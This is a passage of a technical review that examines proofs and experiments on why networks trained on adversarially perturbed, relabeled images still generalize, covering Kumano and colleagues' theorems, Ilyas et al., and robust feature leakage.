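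The exceptions are inputs that correlate strongly with a few training images and hardly at all with the rest. The simplest example is a copy of a training image, and another is a sum of three training images. For such inputs, both terms have order d/N, and one memorized wrong label can determine the prediction. Kumano and colleagues argue that test sets rarely contain near-copies of training images, so most test images should be safe.

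The result also depends on the assumption that |Σ λ_n y_n ⟨x_n, z⟩| grows as fast as Σ λ_n |⟨x_n, z⟩|, meaning that the test image's correlations with the two classes don't cancel each other out. If the signs of y_n⟨x_n, z⟩ were as random as coin flips, F(z) would stay at order 1 instead of growing like √N, the perturbation term would shrink to order d/N, and neither term would dominate. The √N advantage therefore comes entirely from this assumption. Kumano and colleagues take this property of the data as given, but it is plausible for data with real classes, since a new picture of a class should resemble the training pictures of that class more than the others.

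When all the labels are flipped, the first term does not average out, so Kumano and colleagues need a further assumption about robust and non-robust features.

### Training on noise

In the next version of the problem, the second network trains on noise instead of real images. Kumano and colleagues draw N′ noise images, with every coordinate uniform between −1 and 1, choose a random target for each, and add the perturbation computed from the first network. Using noise removes accidental clues to the label, such as a horse in the background of a frog photograph labeled "horse".

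The second network's decision function keeps its form, with noise pictures in place of the original images:

G(z) = Σ λ′_n t_n ⟨X_n, z⟩ / Σ λ′_n + ε F(z)/‖q‖

Because the noise is independent of everything else, the inner product of a noise picture with an input of length Θ(√d) has size √d, and averaging N′ of these products with random signs leaves about √(d/N′). For the second term, Kumano and colleagues assume that |F(z)| is at least of order 1. With the largest permitted budget, of order √(d/N′), this term has size d/√(NN′). The ratio of the second term to the noise term is √(d/N), which grows without limit because the theorem also requires d > N′² and N′ ≥ N.

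The paper gives a smaller rate for the noise contribution, √d/N′. Its proof treats a sum as being of order 1/d, although one of the paper's lemmas bounds that sum by a constant. The estimate above does not use that step, and it still implies that the two networks agree with high probability.

Kumano and colleagues state this agreement for any input and call the requirement on |F(z)| mild, but it excludes many inputs. For a random input unrelated to the training data, F(z) has size about √(N/d), which goes to zero when d exceeds N². At such inputs the two terms have the same order, and the networks may disagree.

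Training images do meet the requirement, because each one contributes a term of order 1 to its own F. If d and N′ are large enough, a second network trained only on noise with perturbations therefore classifies all of the first network's training images correctly, with probability at least 99.99%. When the perturbations are added to real images instead, the training images are among the exceptions, because the second network has memorized new labels for them.

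### Changing only a few pixels

The same reasoning applies to sparse perturbations, where the attacker may change only k of the d input values but may change them by a lot. The attacker picks the k coordinates in which q is largest and sets the rest of the perturbation to zero. The perturbation is still a weighted sum of training images, restricted to those k positions.

For test inputs weakly correlated with all the training images, the perturbation term now has order √(dk/N), while the term from the relabeled images has order d/N. If the attacker changes a fixed fraction of the coordinates, the ratio of the first term to the second again grows like √N. If the attacker changes a fixed number of pixels as the images get larger, the proof applies only if the training set grows faster than the dimension.

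Kumano and colleagues ran this attack on synthetic data with 10,000 input values. The second network reached 93% accuracy when the attack could change 500 values, 64% when it could change ten, and 51%, which is chance, when it could change only one. They also derive similar results for attacks that limit the largest change to any one value (the L∞ norm), where the perturbation consists of the signs of q.

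### The permitted perturbations are too small to fool the first network

The theorem of Frei and colleagues applies to the second network only if the perturbed images are also nearly orthogonal. But every perturbation adds a multiple of the same vector, which makes the images less orthogonal, so this condition severely limits how large the perturbations can be.

The simplest case is a training set of exactly orthogonal images, all of length R. The weights λ_n are then equal, and every training image lies at distance R/√N from the first network's boundary. An attack has to move an image at least that far to change its class. Write the budget as ε = cR/√N, so that a successful attack needs c > 1. After the attack, two images can have an inner product as large as 2εR/√N + ε², or (2c + c²)R²/N. The orthogonality condition allows at most about γ³R²/(3N). This gives

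2c + c² ≤ γ³/3

Since γ is less than 1, c must be below 0.155, so the perturbation can cover at most about 15% of the distance to the boundary.

The condition that Kumano and colleagues actually state is much stricter, because it rests on worst-case bounds. For inputs of equal length it implies roughly

ε ≤ γ⁵√(1 − γ) R / (6(3 + γ³)√N)

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 0.0084R/√N when γ is about 0.9. It is 0.0012R/√N for γ = 0.5 and about 0.0000005R/√N for γ = 0.1. Even at the maximum, the permitted budget is more than a hundred times too small to fool the first network on orthogonal data.

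Even when the data are only nearly orthogonal, no perturbed image covered by the theorem for real images fools the first network. Frei and colleagues also prove that the network's boundary has close to the largest possible margin. Combined with the orthogonality condition, this means every training image is at least 0.5R_min/√N from the boundary, which is still about sixty times the largest permitted perturbation.

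Order notation hides this, because the permitted budget and the distance to the boundary both have order √(d/N). *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that a perturbation of that order is enough to fool a closely related network, which has one hidden layer of ordinary ReLUs and is trained on nearly orthogonal data. Adding or subtracting a single vector proportional to Σ y_n x_n flips the prediction on every training example. The direction is essentially the one that Kumano and colleagues use, but the constant in front is larger.

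The theorem can still hold when attacks fail to change the first network's predictions, since the second classifier in the linear model also learns from failed attacks. But Ilyas and colleagues observed learning from attacks that did change the first network's predictions, and the theorem for real images covers only much weaker attacks.

Small perturbations also need a lot of data to have any effect. When the images are exactly orthogonal, the most favorable test input of length R points along q. For that input, the perturbation term is εR and the relabeled images contribute a random amount of typical size R²/N, so the ratio of the first to the second is c√N. With c = 0.0084, the perturbation term reaches twice the typical size of the random contribution only when N is about 57,000. Frei and colleagues show that random inputs are nearly orthogonal enough if d is at least of order N², which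 here means more than 3 billion input values per image.

The noise version is less restrictive. A random noise picture is typically only about 0.6 from the boundary, however large d is, while the permitted budget can grow to about γ^1.5 · √d/(3√N′). When d is far larger than N′, the attack can therefore change the first network's prediction on noise, although a noise picture has no correct class.

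### Photographs cannot be nearly orthogonal enough

The standard datasets have too many images to meet the proof's condition on overlaps. If the overlaps of each input with all the others add up to less than its own squared length, the inputs are linearly independent, and at most d inputs of d numbers each can be linearly independent. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, and MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 numbers. Even two classes of CIFAR-10 contain 10,000 training images, more than three times the limit. Rescaling or centering the pixels does not change this.

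Frei and colleagues also looked for signs of the same collapse in networks their theory doesn't cover. Under the theorem, all neurons share two weight vectors, so the stable rank is at most 2. When they trained two-layer ReLU networks with 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, the stable rank never dropped below 74 in a million steps with the default starting weights, but it fell to 3.25 with starting weights fifty times smaller. Networks trained on photographs can therefore come close to the theorem's regime, but they stay far from it with the usual settings.

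In their later paper on wide networks, Kumano and colleagues call the budget in their first proof "unrealistically tight". In practice, researchers choose budgets that grow with √d and do not shrink as the training set grows. They add that even Gaussian data violate the orthogonality condition when the number of samples is well above the dimension.

### Synthetic experiments outside the theorem's conditions

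To test the noise version, Kumano and colleagues generated "natural" images whose coordinates were uniform between −1 and 1 and gave them random labels. They trained a one-hidden-layer network on these images, added its perturbations to fresh noise, and trained a second network on the result for 100,000 epochs. They measured how often the second network gave the first network's training images their original labels. Because those labels were random, a high score means that the perturbations passed on labels the first network had memorized.

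In the standard run, with d = 10,000, N = 1,000, N′ = 10,000 and ε = 0.78, the second network scored 99%. Networks trained on noise without perturbations stayed near 50%. Kumano and colleagues then varied one quantity at a time.

None of these runs meets the theorem's conditions. In the standard run, a training image has a squared length of about 3,333, so the largest permitted inner product is 3,333/3,000, or about 1.1, even with γ close to 1. Two random images typically have an inner product of about 33, and the largest among half a million pairs is around 165. With 1,000 training images, d would have to exceed roughly 200 million for the condition to hold. When N and d are both 10,000, the permitted inner product falls to 0.11, while the typical one is still 33.

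The formula for G can hold even where the proof does not apply. If all the weights are equal, it predicts an accuracy of about

Φ( ε√(d/3N) / √(ε²/3 + d/9N′) )

where Φ is the normal probability from the linear model's worked example. The numerator is the push that the perturbations give a training image towards its original label. The two terms under the root come from interference by the other training images and from the randomly labeled noise. The table compares this calculation with the measured accuracies.

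| Quantity varied | Values | Measured accuracy | Accuracy from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension d | 100; 500; 1,000; 10,000 | 63%; 69%; 80%; 99% | 62%; 76%; 83%; 99% |
| Noise pictures N′ | 1; 10; 100; 10,000 | 52%; 54%; 65%; 99% | 52%; 55%; 66%; 99% |
| First network's training images N | 1,000; 2,000; 5,000; 10,000 | 99%; 98%; 90%; 80% | 99%; 96%; 87%; 79% |
| Budget ε | 0.01; 0.05; 0.1; 0.78 | 51%; 59%; 67%; 99% | 52%; 61%; 71%; 99% |

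The largest gap is seven percentage points, at d = 500. This is close agreement for a formula with no fitted constants, especially since Kumano and colleagues attacked the network itself with projected gradient descent instead of using the flat boundary. They did this because they could not compute the weights λ_n that the theoretical attack requires. The mechanism in the proof, in which random labels average out and perturbations add up, therefore seems to operate well outside the conditions the proof covers.

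Accuracy falls from 99% to 80% as the first network's training set grows, because a perturbation of the same length has to encode ten times as many unrelated labels. If the labels followed a pattern, additional images would reinforce one another, as they do in the linear model with two Gaussian classes.

### Digits, clothing and photographs

Kumano and colleagues also trained deep networks on real datasets, using a six-layer convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a WideResNet for CIFAR-10. The target labels were random. The table gives the second network's accuracy on clean test images. It adds results for sparse attacks, L∞ attacks and noise images to the L2 results given earlier. The sparse attacks could change 10 pixels on MNIST, 35 on Fashion-MNIST and 150 on CIFAR-10. In the same order, the L2 budgets were 2.0, 2.0 and 0.5, and the L∞ budgets were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1.

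| Dataset | Images, sparse | Images, L2 | Images, L∞ | Noise, sparse | Noise, L2 | Noise, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.4% | 92.9% | 89.1% | 33.2% | 27.9% | 31.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.5% | 54.8% | 61.4% | 26.2% | 30.2% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.9% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 9.9% | 10.2% | 9.7% |

Sparse perturbations on photographs gave 54.9% accuracy, which fits the prediction that a modest share of the pixels can carry enough information. Sparse perturbations on Fashion-MNIST images failed completely. Kumano and colleagues suggest that 35 pixels cannot outweigh a garment that fills most of the picture. Sparse perturbations on noise did better, at 26.2%, which is consistent with that explanation.

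The results on noise fit the theory less well. The proof needs weaker assumptions for noise than for real images and guarantees agreement on more inputs, so the second network should learn at least as well from perturbed noise as from perturbed images. In seven of the nine comparisons, its accuracy was lower with noise, usually by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10 it learned nothing from noise, while the same kinds of perturbation on photographs gave accuracies as high as 77.2%. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Kumano and colleagues increased the number of noise images from 60,000 to as many as 1.2 million. Several of the accuracies rose, but others hardly changed, even though the researchers reported the best score from any point in training.

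They attribute the failure on CIFAR-10 to the difference between noise and natural images, and to the second network's inability to extract features from noise that also work on photographs. The proof suggests another possible cause. When the boundary is flat, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the attacker gets the same gradient from a noise picture as from a photograph. In a deep network, the gradient depends on the input, and at a noise picture it may contain little that is relevant to photographs. A proof that accounts for this has to let each perturbation depend on the image it was computed for, which becomes possible when the hidden layer is very wide.

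## What does the proof for very wide networks add?

Kumano and colleagues presented their second proof at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 and revised it in January 2025. They no longer assume a flat boundary or nearly orthogonal data, and instead assume that the hidden layer is very wide. Under this assumption, each perturbation is still close to a weighted sum of the training images, but the weights depend on the image being attacked.

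### The network and its training time

The network again has two classes and one trainable hidden layer. Its formula is

f(x) = Σ a_j φ(⟨w_j, x⟩ + b_j)

where the sum runs over m hidden units. Each unit now has a trainable bias b_j, a number added to its input, and φ can be the ordinary ReLU or the leaky ReLU. The output weights a_j stay fixed.

The weights and biases all start out random, with variance 1/d for the entries of w_j, 1 for the biases and 1/m for the output weights. For an image of length √d, whose coordinates have a typical size of 1, the starting input to each hidden unit has a typical size of about 1.4, however wide the layer is.

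The main theorems use the loss −y f(x), which Kumano and colleagues call the identity loss. This is the same loss that turned gradient descent into averaging in the linear model. It never levels off, so every example affects the weights with constant strength throughout training. The first network trains for time T_f and the second for time T_g, and both times can be short. More general versions of the theorems cover other losses, including the exponential and logistic ones.

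### Lazy training

Suppose that each hidden unit keeps the same state throughout training, either "on" (its input is positive) or "off" (its input is negative). Gradient flow then changes the weights of unit j by

(a_j T_f / N) Σ y_n s_nj x_n

where s_nj is again the slope of φ for unit j at image x_n: 1 if the unit is on and γ if it is off, with γ = 0 for the ordinary ReLU.

The factor a_j typically has size 1/√m. Inner products between images are at most of order d, so training changes a unit's input by at most about dT_f/√m. As the layer widens, this change shrinks while the starting input stays at about 1.4, so almost no unit's input crosses zero. This justifies the assumption that units keep their states.

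The output can still change a lot, because the small changes add up. If dT_f = 100 and the layer has a million units, each unit's input changes by at most about 0.1, but the output can change by about 100.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when a model follows nearly the same path as its linear approximation around the starting weights. They trace this behavior to the scale of the output rather than to width as such. As the width m of a two-layer network grows, training becomes lazy if the output is multiplied by 1/√m, but not if it is multiplied by 1/m.

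A lazy network's output is nearly linear in its weights but not in the image, because different images switch on different units. The decision boundary can therefore bend.

### How wide the layer has to be

For the identity loss, the theorems require

m > C d² (T_f + T_g)²

where C stands for constants and logarithmic factors, here and in the conditions below. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so d² is about 9.4 million. If the two training times add up to 1 and C is 1, the layer needs 9.4 million units and 29 billion weights. ResNet-50 has roughly 25 million weights in total.

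The factor d² comes from assuming inner products of order d, so data with smaller inner products need less width. Losses that level off once the network classifies the examples confidently also reduce the required width. Shorter training does too, but it makes other conditions of the theorems harder to meet.

### Each perturbation is a weighted sum of training images

The attack is a single step of length ε along the gradient of the trained network f with respect to the pixels. At the image x_n, this gradient is Σ a_j s_nj w_j, where the w_j are the trained weights. These are the starting weights plus the change given above, so the gradient has one part from the starting weights and one from the change.

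The starting weights contribute a random vector with a length of order 1. The learned part is

(T_f / N) Σ_k y_k x_k (Σ_j a_j² s_nj s_kj)

Since a_j² averages 1/m, the sum in brackets is close to an average over all hidden units. In a wide layer it approaches a fixed number, Φ(x_n, x_k), which is the expected product of a random unit's slopes at the two images. (This Φ takes two images and is unrelated to the normal probability in the earlier calculations.) Kumano and colleagues conclude that the perturbation r_n is parallel to

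T_f q(x_n) + ξ_n, where q(x) = (1/N) Σ_k y_k Φ(x, x_k) x_k

and the remainder ξ_n has bounded length apart from logarithmic factors. The target class determines whether the perturbation points along this vector or against it.

For the ordinary ReLU, Φ is the probability that a random unit is on for both images. If both have length √d, Φ is 1/2 when they are identical, 1/3 when at right angles and 1/4 when opposite. Images similar to the one under attack therefore get more weight in the perturbation, but at most twice as much as any other image of the same length. As a result, the perturbation differs only modestly from the plain average of y_k x_k in the linear model.

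Every training image appears in q with its label, so a single perturbation can again contain information about the whole training set. But a perturbation has only d numbers, so it cannot preserve every image when there are more images than pixels.

### Short training leaves mostly random weights in the perturbation

The learned part of the gradient has a length of up to about T_f√d, while the part from the starting weights has a length of about 1. The perturbation therefore reflects the training data only if T_f is well above 1/√d. Longer training and more pixels both make it reflect the data more closely.

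A network can be easy to fool before it reaches that point. Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that one small gradient step, of constant length for inputs of length √d, changes the prediction of a lazily trained two-layer ReLU network. In their setting the weights move so little that dT_f is of order 1, and the learned part of the gradient has length only about 1/√d. The attack mainly exploits the random starting weights.

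Such perturbations can still be easy to learn. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that a linear classifier can separate one-step perturbations by their labels when the attacked two-layer network is at or near its random initialization. An untrained network has no information about the classes, so a second network could perfectly fit perturbations made by attacking it and still learn nothing about clean images.

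### A missing term in the formula

The derivation of q assumes that units keep their states. A few units do switch, and they affect the gradient more than the proof allows for.

Each unit that switches changes the gradient by a_j times the unit's whole starting weight vector, or about 1/√m. The share of units that start close enough to zero to switch is of order dT_f/√m, so their number is of order dT_f√m. This number grows as fast as each unit's effect shrinks, so widening the layer does not remove the combined effect. The proof allows only a constant times √m switches. This limit comes from treating a threshold as constant, although the paper's formula for the threshold shrinks like 1/√m.

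The infinitely wide network shows what is missing. Apart from its starting value, the network's output at x is T_f/N times the sum of y_k Φ(x, x_k)(⟨x, x_k⟩ + 1). Because Φ also changes with x, the product rule adds a term to the gradient for each training image:

y_k (⟨x, x_k⟩ + 1) ∇Φ(x, x_k)

The gradient of Φ is a combination of x and x_k, so the perturbation is still a weighted sum of training images, as the theorem states, but with somewhat different weights. The correction is small when inner products are small compared with d. The correction is about a quarter as long as the main term when the network has no biases and there is a single training image, at 60 degrees to the attacked image.

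The theorems on the second network use the same formula, so their conditions are approximate for data with large inner products. The count of switching units also suggests that the theorems need a width larger than d²(T_f + T_g)², though some finite width should be enough.

### Training on the perturbations alone

In the simpler of the two theorems on perturbation learning, the second network sees only the perturbations r_n, without the images, and each target t_n is a coin flip. The second network is also lazy, so its output at a test image z is close to

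(T_g / N) Σ t_n Φ(r_n, z) ⟨r_n, z⟩

The random targets disappear from this sum, as they did in the linear model, because r_n also contains the factor t_n. If the vectors q(x_n) have similar lengths, the sign of the result depends on

ĝ(z) = (1/N) Σ Φ(r_n, z) ⟨q(x_n), z⟩

The corresponding function for the first network is f̂(z) = ⟨q(z), z⟩. The first network classifies z using the weighted sum of training images computed at z, while the second uses an average of the sums computed at all the attacked images.

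Kumano and colleagues prove that the two networks assign z to the same class, with high probability, if z meets three conditions:

- **Margin of the first network:** |f̂(z)| > C(1 + 1/T_f)
- **Margin of the second network:** |ĝ(z)| > C(1/T_f + (√d/ε)(1/T_g + 1/√N))
- **Agreement:** f̂(z) and ĝ(z) have the same sign.

The margin conditions exclude images near either decision boundary, where the random starting weights or an uneven draw of the targets could determine the prediction. The agreement condition excludes images for which the sums computed elsewhere give a different class from the sum at z.

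More pixels help most because, if the budget grows in proportion to √d, both f̂ and ĝ can grow in proportion to d while the thresholds stay the same. Increasing the other quantities helps only up to a point. A larger budget and more training images lower the second threshold, but neither removes the term 1/T_f. Longer training lowers both thresholds, but it leaves the constant in the first and the 1/√N term in the second. The required width also grows with the square of the training time.

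For two classes of CIFAR-10, with N = 10,000 and the usual perturbation budget of ε = 0.5, the factor √d/ε is about 111. If both training times are 1 and C is again 1, the second threshold is about 113. Raising T_g to 100 lowers this threshold to about 3 but raises the required width from about 38 million units to 96 billion.

### Training on perturbed images

The theorem closer to the original experiment adds the perturbations back to the images. Two things change in the conditions. The perturbed image x_n + r_n replaces r_n inside Φ, and the second margin condition becomes

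|ĝ(z)| > C(1/T_f + (√d/ε)(1/T_g + P/√N))

where P is the typical size of ⟨x_n, z⟩ + 1 over the training images (the root of its mean square). The new factor comes from the randomly labeled images. Their contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a remainder proportional to P/√N. Since P can be of order d, this version needs many more training images.

The condition also requires the budget ε to be at least of order √(d/N). This is because ĝ is an average of inner products with the training images, multiplied by factors below 1, so it cannot be much larger than P. The scale √(d/N) also determined whether the second classifier succeeded in the linear model.

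The proof for nearly orthogonal data instead allowed budgets only up to order √(d/N). The wide-network theorem covers the larger budgets which that proof excluded. For two classes of CIFAR-10, √(d/N) is 0.55, slightly above the usual budget of 0.5, so whether the theorem could apply there depends on unspecified constants.

### When the networks agree

The agreement condition is hard to check directly because Φ appears in it twice. Kumano and colleagues give a simpler condition that guarantees it for both theorems:

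|Σ y_n ⟨x_n, z⟩| / max_x Σ c(x_n, x) |⟨x_n, z⟩| > (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

The maximum runs over the training images and z, and c is a factor between 0.34 and 1 that depends on how similar two images are. The ratio is large when z correlates positively with most images of one class and negatively with most images of the other.

The threshold on the right is 1 for the ordinary ReLU (γ = 0) and 1/3 for a leaky ReLU with slope γ = 0.5. Suppose all the inner products have the same size, and a share p of the products y_n⟨x_n, z⟩ have the same sign. If the images have length √d and are nearly at right angles, c is about 0.49. The condition then requires p to exceed about 75% for the ordinary ReLU and 58% for the leaky one. If c were 1 for every pair, p would have to exceed two thirds for the leaky ReLU, and the ordinary ReLU could never meet the condition because the ratio cannot exceed 1.

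When the condition holds, Φ does not affect the signs of f̂ and ĝ. Both have the sign of Σ y_n⟨x_n, z⟩, which is the decision of the averaging rule from the linear model. Agreement is therefore easiest to verify on images that a linear classifier would classify the same way.

### The two proofs side by side

Both proofs assume two classes, one trainable hidden layer and gradient flow, but their other assumptions differ. Both show that the second network agrees with the first, not that it is accurate.

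| | Proof for nearly orthogonal data | Proof for wide networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nearly orthogonal | No restriction |
| Attack | Gradient of the flat boundary | One gradient step on the network itself |
| Perturbation budget | At most of order √(d/N) | No fixed limit |
| Loss | Exponential or logistic | Any differentiable loss that never rises as y f(x) grows |
| Training time | Infinite | Any |
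| Biases | None | Allowed |
| Activation | Leaky ReLU | ReLU or leaky ReLU |
| Width | Any | At least of order d²(T_f + T_g)² for the identity loss |
| Where the networks agree | Most inputs, as N and d grow | Inputs that meet the margin and agreement conditions |

Kumano and colleagues describe the new assumptions, apart from the width, as much milder. That is true of the assumptions about data, attack and training. But some of the old restrictions reappear as conditions on the test image, because the thresholds are impossible to reach when the budget is very small or the training time is very short.

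### Experiments on Gaussian data, digits and clothing

In the main experiment, described earlier, the data came from two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions, and the second network trained only on perturbations of length 0.01. Both networks had 100 hidden units and ordinary ReLUs, and the first trained on 1,000 examples. Kumano and colleagues varied the width from 1 to 1,000 units and found that the agreement was stable when the layer was wide enough.

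They take this as evidence that about 100 units are enough to verify the theorems on high-dimensional Gaussian data. But the experiment does not meet the theorems' conditions. They trained each network for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 or 1, which is a training time of at least 100. For that training time, the width formula gives at least 400 million units, even with C = 1.

For a typical test point, the ratio in the simpler agreement condition can also be estimated, and it is about 1.7, above the ReLU threshold of 1. By similar estimates, f̂ is about 3, above its threshold of about 1, but ĝ is about 1.1, far below its threshold of at least 32. Perturbation learning therefore worked well outside the range that the theorem guarantees, as it did in the synthetic experiments for the earlier proof. The results support the mechanism in which labels cancel and perturbations accumulate,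 but they do not test whether lazy training makes it work.

An appendix adds further tests:

- Gaussian data with a mean of zero and random labels, where the first network can only memorize.
- Perturbed Gaussian images, with up to 10,000 dimensions and 10,000 examples.
- MNIST images of the digits 1 and 2.
- Fashion-MNIST images of T-shirts and ankle boots.

For the real images, the standard setup had 100 hidden units and a perturbation budget of 0.14, which changes each of the 784 pixels by about 0.005 on average. The researchers trained on perturbations alone and on perturbed images, and plotted accuracy and agreement against the budget, width, slope and training times. The curves have no error bars or tabulated values, and for each setting the researchers selected the best result from several learning rates. A linear classifier can easily separate both pairs of classes, so these tests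 provide little evidence about data that need a curved boundary.

### "Any data distribution"

The abstract states that "the results hold for any data distribution", and the theorems place no restriction on the training data. They therefore apply far more widely than a proof that excludes every standard image dataset. But they guarantee agreement only at test images that meet their conditions, and some datasets have few such images or none.

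Suppose the training images are Gaussian noise with mean zero, the labels are coin flips, and N = d. At a new image, f̂ typically has a size of about 0.3, while its threshold is of order 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for most new images, which is reasonable because there is no pattern to learn.

A learnable dataset can also fail. One example uses the four clusters from Frei and colleagues, with centers ±μ₁ in class +1 and ±μ₂ in class −1. Suppose the clusters are equally common and very tight, and μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular and have length √d. No flat boundary can separate these classes, but a wide ReLU network can. The formula gives f̂ = d/16 at ±μ₁ and −d/16 at ±μ₂, so the first network classifies all four clusters correctly.

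An attack towards class +1 moves an image at μ₁ along +μ₁, and an image at −μ₁ along −μ₁. It moves an image at μ₂ along −μ₂, and an image at −μ₂ along +μ₂. An attack towards class −1 reverses each move, so it uses the same four directions. Each direction therefore occurs equally often with each label, and a second network trained on the perturbations alone has nothing to learn. In the theorem, ĝ averages to zero at every cluster center, so the theorem's margin condition fails.

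Adding the perturbations back to the images solves the problem. Many hidden units are on for images near μ₁ and off for images near −μ₁, so the network can respond differently to the same perturbation on different images. For small perturbations, ĝ is now d/256 at μ₁ and −μ₁, and −d/256 at the other two centers. With enough training images, the second network agrees with the first on all four clusters.

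In this example, a perturbation is informative only when combined with the image it was computed for. Something similar may help explain why deep networks learned from perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs but not from perturbed noise, but the example does not establish that.

### Networks that are not lazy

Lazy training makes the proof possible, but it poorly describes the networks that classify photographs well. Chizat and colleagues widened two standard image networks to help the lazy versions perform better, then compared lazy and normal training on CIFAR-10. A VGG-11 network reached 61.7% accuracy with lazy training and 89.7% with normal training. A ResNet reached 56.7% with lazy training and 91.0% with normal training. They also mention a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4%, still well below normal training.

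By comparison, the second network of Ilyas and colleagues reached 63.3% after training only on randomly relabeled adversarial images. It outperformed both of these lazy networks, even though they had trained on correct labels. A theory of lazy networks is therefore unlikely to account for everything an ordinary deep network learns from perturbations. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that practical networks are deeper and not necessarily wider, and that their proof covers only low-level features, meaning the training images themselves.

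The alternative is feature learning, which *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) describes as a broad term for learning that departs from the lazy regime. The proof for nearly orthogonal data is an example, but its data assumptions reduce the result to a flat boundary. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no extension of either proof to deeper networks or to feature learning on more realistic data.

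The closest related result is about the first network. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) studied a two-layer convolutional network on artificial data that contain both robust and non-robust features. They proved that standard training mainly learns the non-robust feature and that adversarial perturbations point against it. Adversarial training strengthens the robust feature and suppresses the non-robust one. A similar analysis of a second network, trained on those perturbations with new labels, would connect perturbation learning to non-robust features more directly than either existing proof does.

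## Why does it work even when the visible content always points to the wrong class?

Deterministic relabeling is harder to explain than random relabeling because the mislabeled content no longer cancels out. It adds up across images just as the perturbations do, and a network could fit every training label by learning only the misleading link between visible content and label. The second network still relied more on the perturbations. This result is also stronger evidence for non-robust features than the random relabeling result, since robust features can only lower the network's accuracy on clean images.

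### How much do robust features contribute?

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh measured how much a classifier can learn from the two relabeled sets using robust features alone. The features were ten weighted sums of the pixel values, one per class, taken from a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to resist attacks. Because they are linear, Goh could verify their robustness with algebra rather than by trying attacks. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on only those ten numbers for each image. It scored 23.5% on clean test images after training on the random set and 6.81% after training on the deterministic set.

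The 23.5% accuracy is well above the 10% expected from guessing, so robust features explain part of the success with random labels. Goh compares it with 88%, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The corresponding CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, which makes the robust share look larger. Goh also calls 23.5% a weak lower bound, because nonlinear robust features might leak more. With deterministic labels, robust features pushed accuracy below chance, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7% accuracy.

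Both numbers are close to the 25.2% and 5.8% from the control with a robust first network. That control also limited the second network mostly to robust information. One weakness is that Goh verified robustness only up to a distance of 0.25, half the attack's budget. This matters little for the deterministic set, because the linear classifier would have scored above chance if the attack had reversed these features.

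### Which association does the second network prefer?

In a reply printed with *Robust Feature Leakage*, Ilyas and colleagues called leakage a valid concern. They argued, however, that the random set still shows that attacks alter features and that networks can learn from data that look mislabeled. As evidence that a network can prefer non-robust features to robust ones, they cited the deterministic result described earlier, in which 43.7% of predictions matched the true class and 16.2% matched the misleading rule.

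The remaining 40.1% of predictions went to the other eight classes, about 5% each. The class favored by the misleading rule received about three times as many predictions as a typical wrong class. This suggests the network had also learned something from the visible objects.

Kumano and colleagues made the same comparison on three datasets with three kinds of attack. The table adds their deterministic results for sparse and L∞ attacks to the accuracies given earlier.

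| Dataset | L2, random | L2, deterministic | Sparse, random | Sparse, deterministic | L∞, random | L∞, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 28.4% | 0.7% | 89.1% | 10.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 10.5% | 1.3% | 61.4% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 54.9% | 16.8% | 77.2% | 51.5% |

With deterministic labels, training on sparse or L∞ perturbations did not always produce a network that classified clean images correctly. With sparse perturbations on MNIST, the second network classified fewer than 1% of clean digits correctly, as expected of a network that has learned the misleading rule. With L∞ perturbations on MNIST, accuracy was 89.1% with random labels but only at chance with deterministic ones. A perturbation can therefore contain plenty of class information and still influence the network less than the visible object does.

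Perturbation size alone does not explain the pattern. On MNIST, the L∞ budget allows a Euclidean length of up to 8.4, about four times the L2 budget, yet it gave much lower accuracy with deterministic labels. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ budget also allows longer perturbations than the L2 budget, but there it gave higher accuracy.

### Two features that disagree

The linear model with two round clouds could not reproduce the success with flipped labels because it had only one useful direction. Adding a second feature with a different scale is enough to reproduce it. The numbers below come from an illustrative calculation, not a published experiment.

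Each input consists of two independent numbers, a robust feature and a non-robust feature. The robust feature averages +1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The non-robust feature averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The attack budget is 0.3, which is too small to reverse the average of the robust feature but three times what is needed to reverse that of the non-robust feature. The non-robust feature is more reliable on clean data, where it alone classifies 97.7% of inputs correctly, compared with 84.1% for the robust feature.

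Both classifiers use the likelihood rule, which predicts the class

sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ)

Here μ = (1, 0.1) is the mean of class +1, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which is diagonal with variances 1 and 0.0025. The rule divides each coordinate of μ by its variance, giving the first classifier weights w = (1, 40). No classifier is more accurate on two Gaussian classes of this kind, and minimizing the logistic loss on unlimited data gives weights that point in the same direction. The first classifier is right on 98.7% of clean inputs.

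The attack moves each input along w, which changes the non-robust feature by 0.30 and the robust feature by less than 0.01. Every label is then flipped, so the inputs now labeled +1 come from class −1. Their robust feature averaged −1 before the attack and averages about −0.99 after it, so it still points to the old class. Their non-robust feature moves from an average of −0.1 to about +0.20, which points to the new class.

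Applying the likelihood rule to these data gives the second classifier weights of about (−0.99, 80). This classifier has learned the robust feature with the wrong sign, but it still classifies 95.5% of clean inputs correctly because the other feature dominates.

The attack moved the average of the non-robust feature from two standard deviations on one side of zero to four on the other. In the relabeled training set, that feature alone predicts more than 99.99% of the labels, while the robust feature alone predicts 84%. The second classifier relies on the non-robust feature because it predicts the new labels better. The feature's small size in Euclidean distance doesn't matter, because the classifier measures each feature relative to its own spread.

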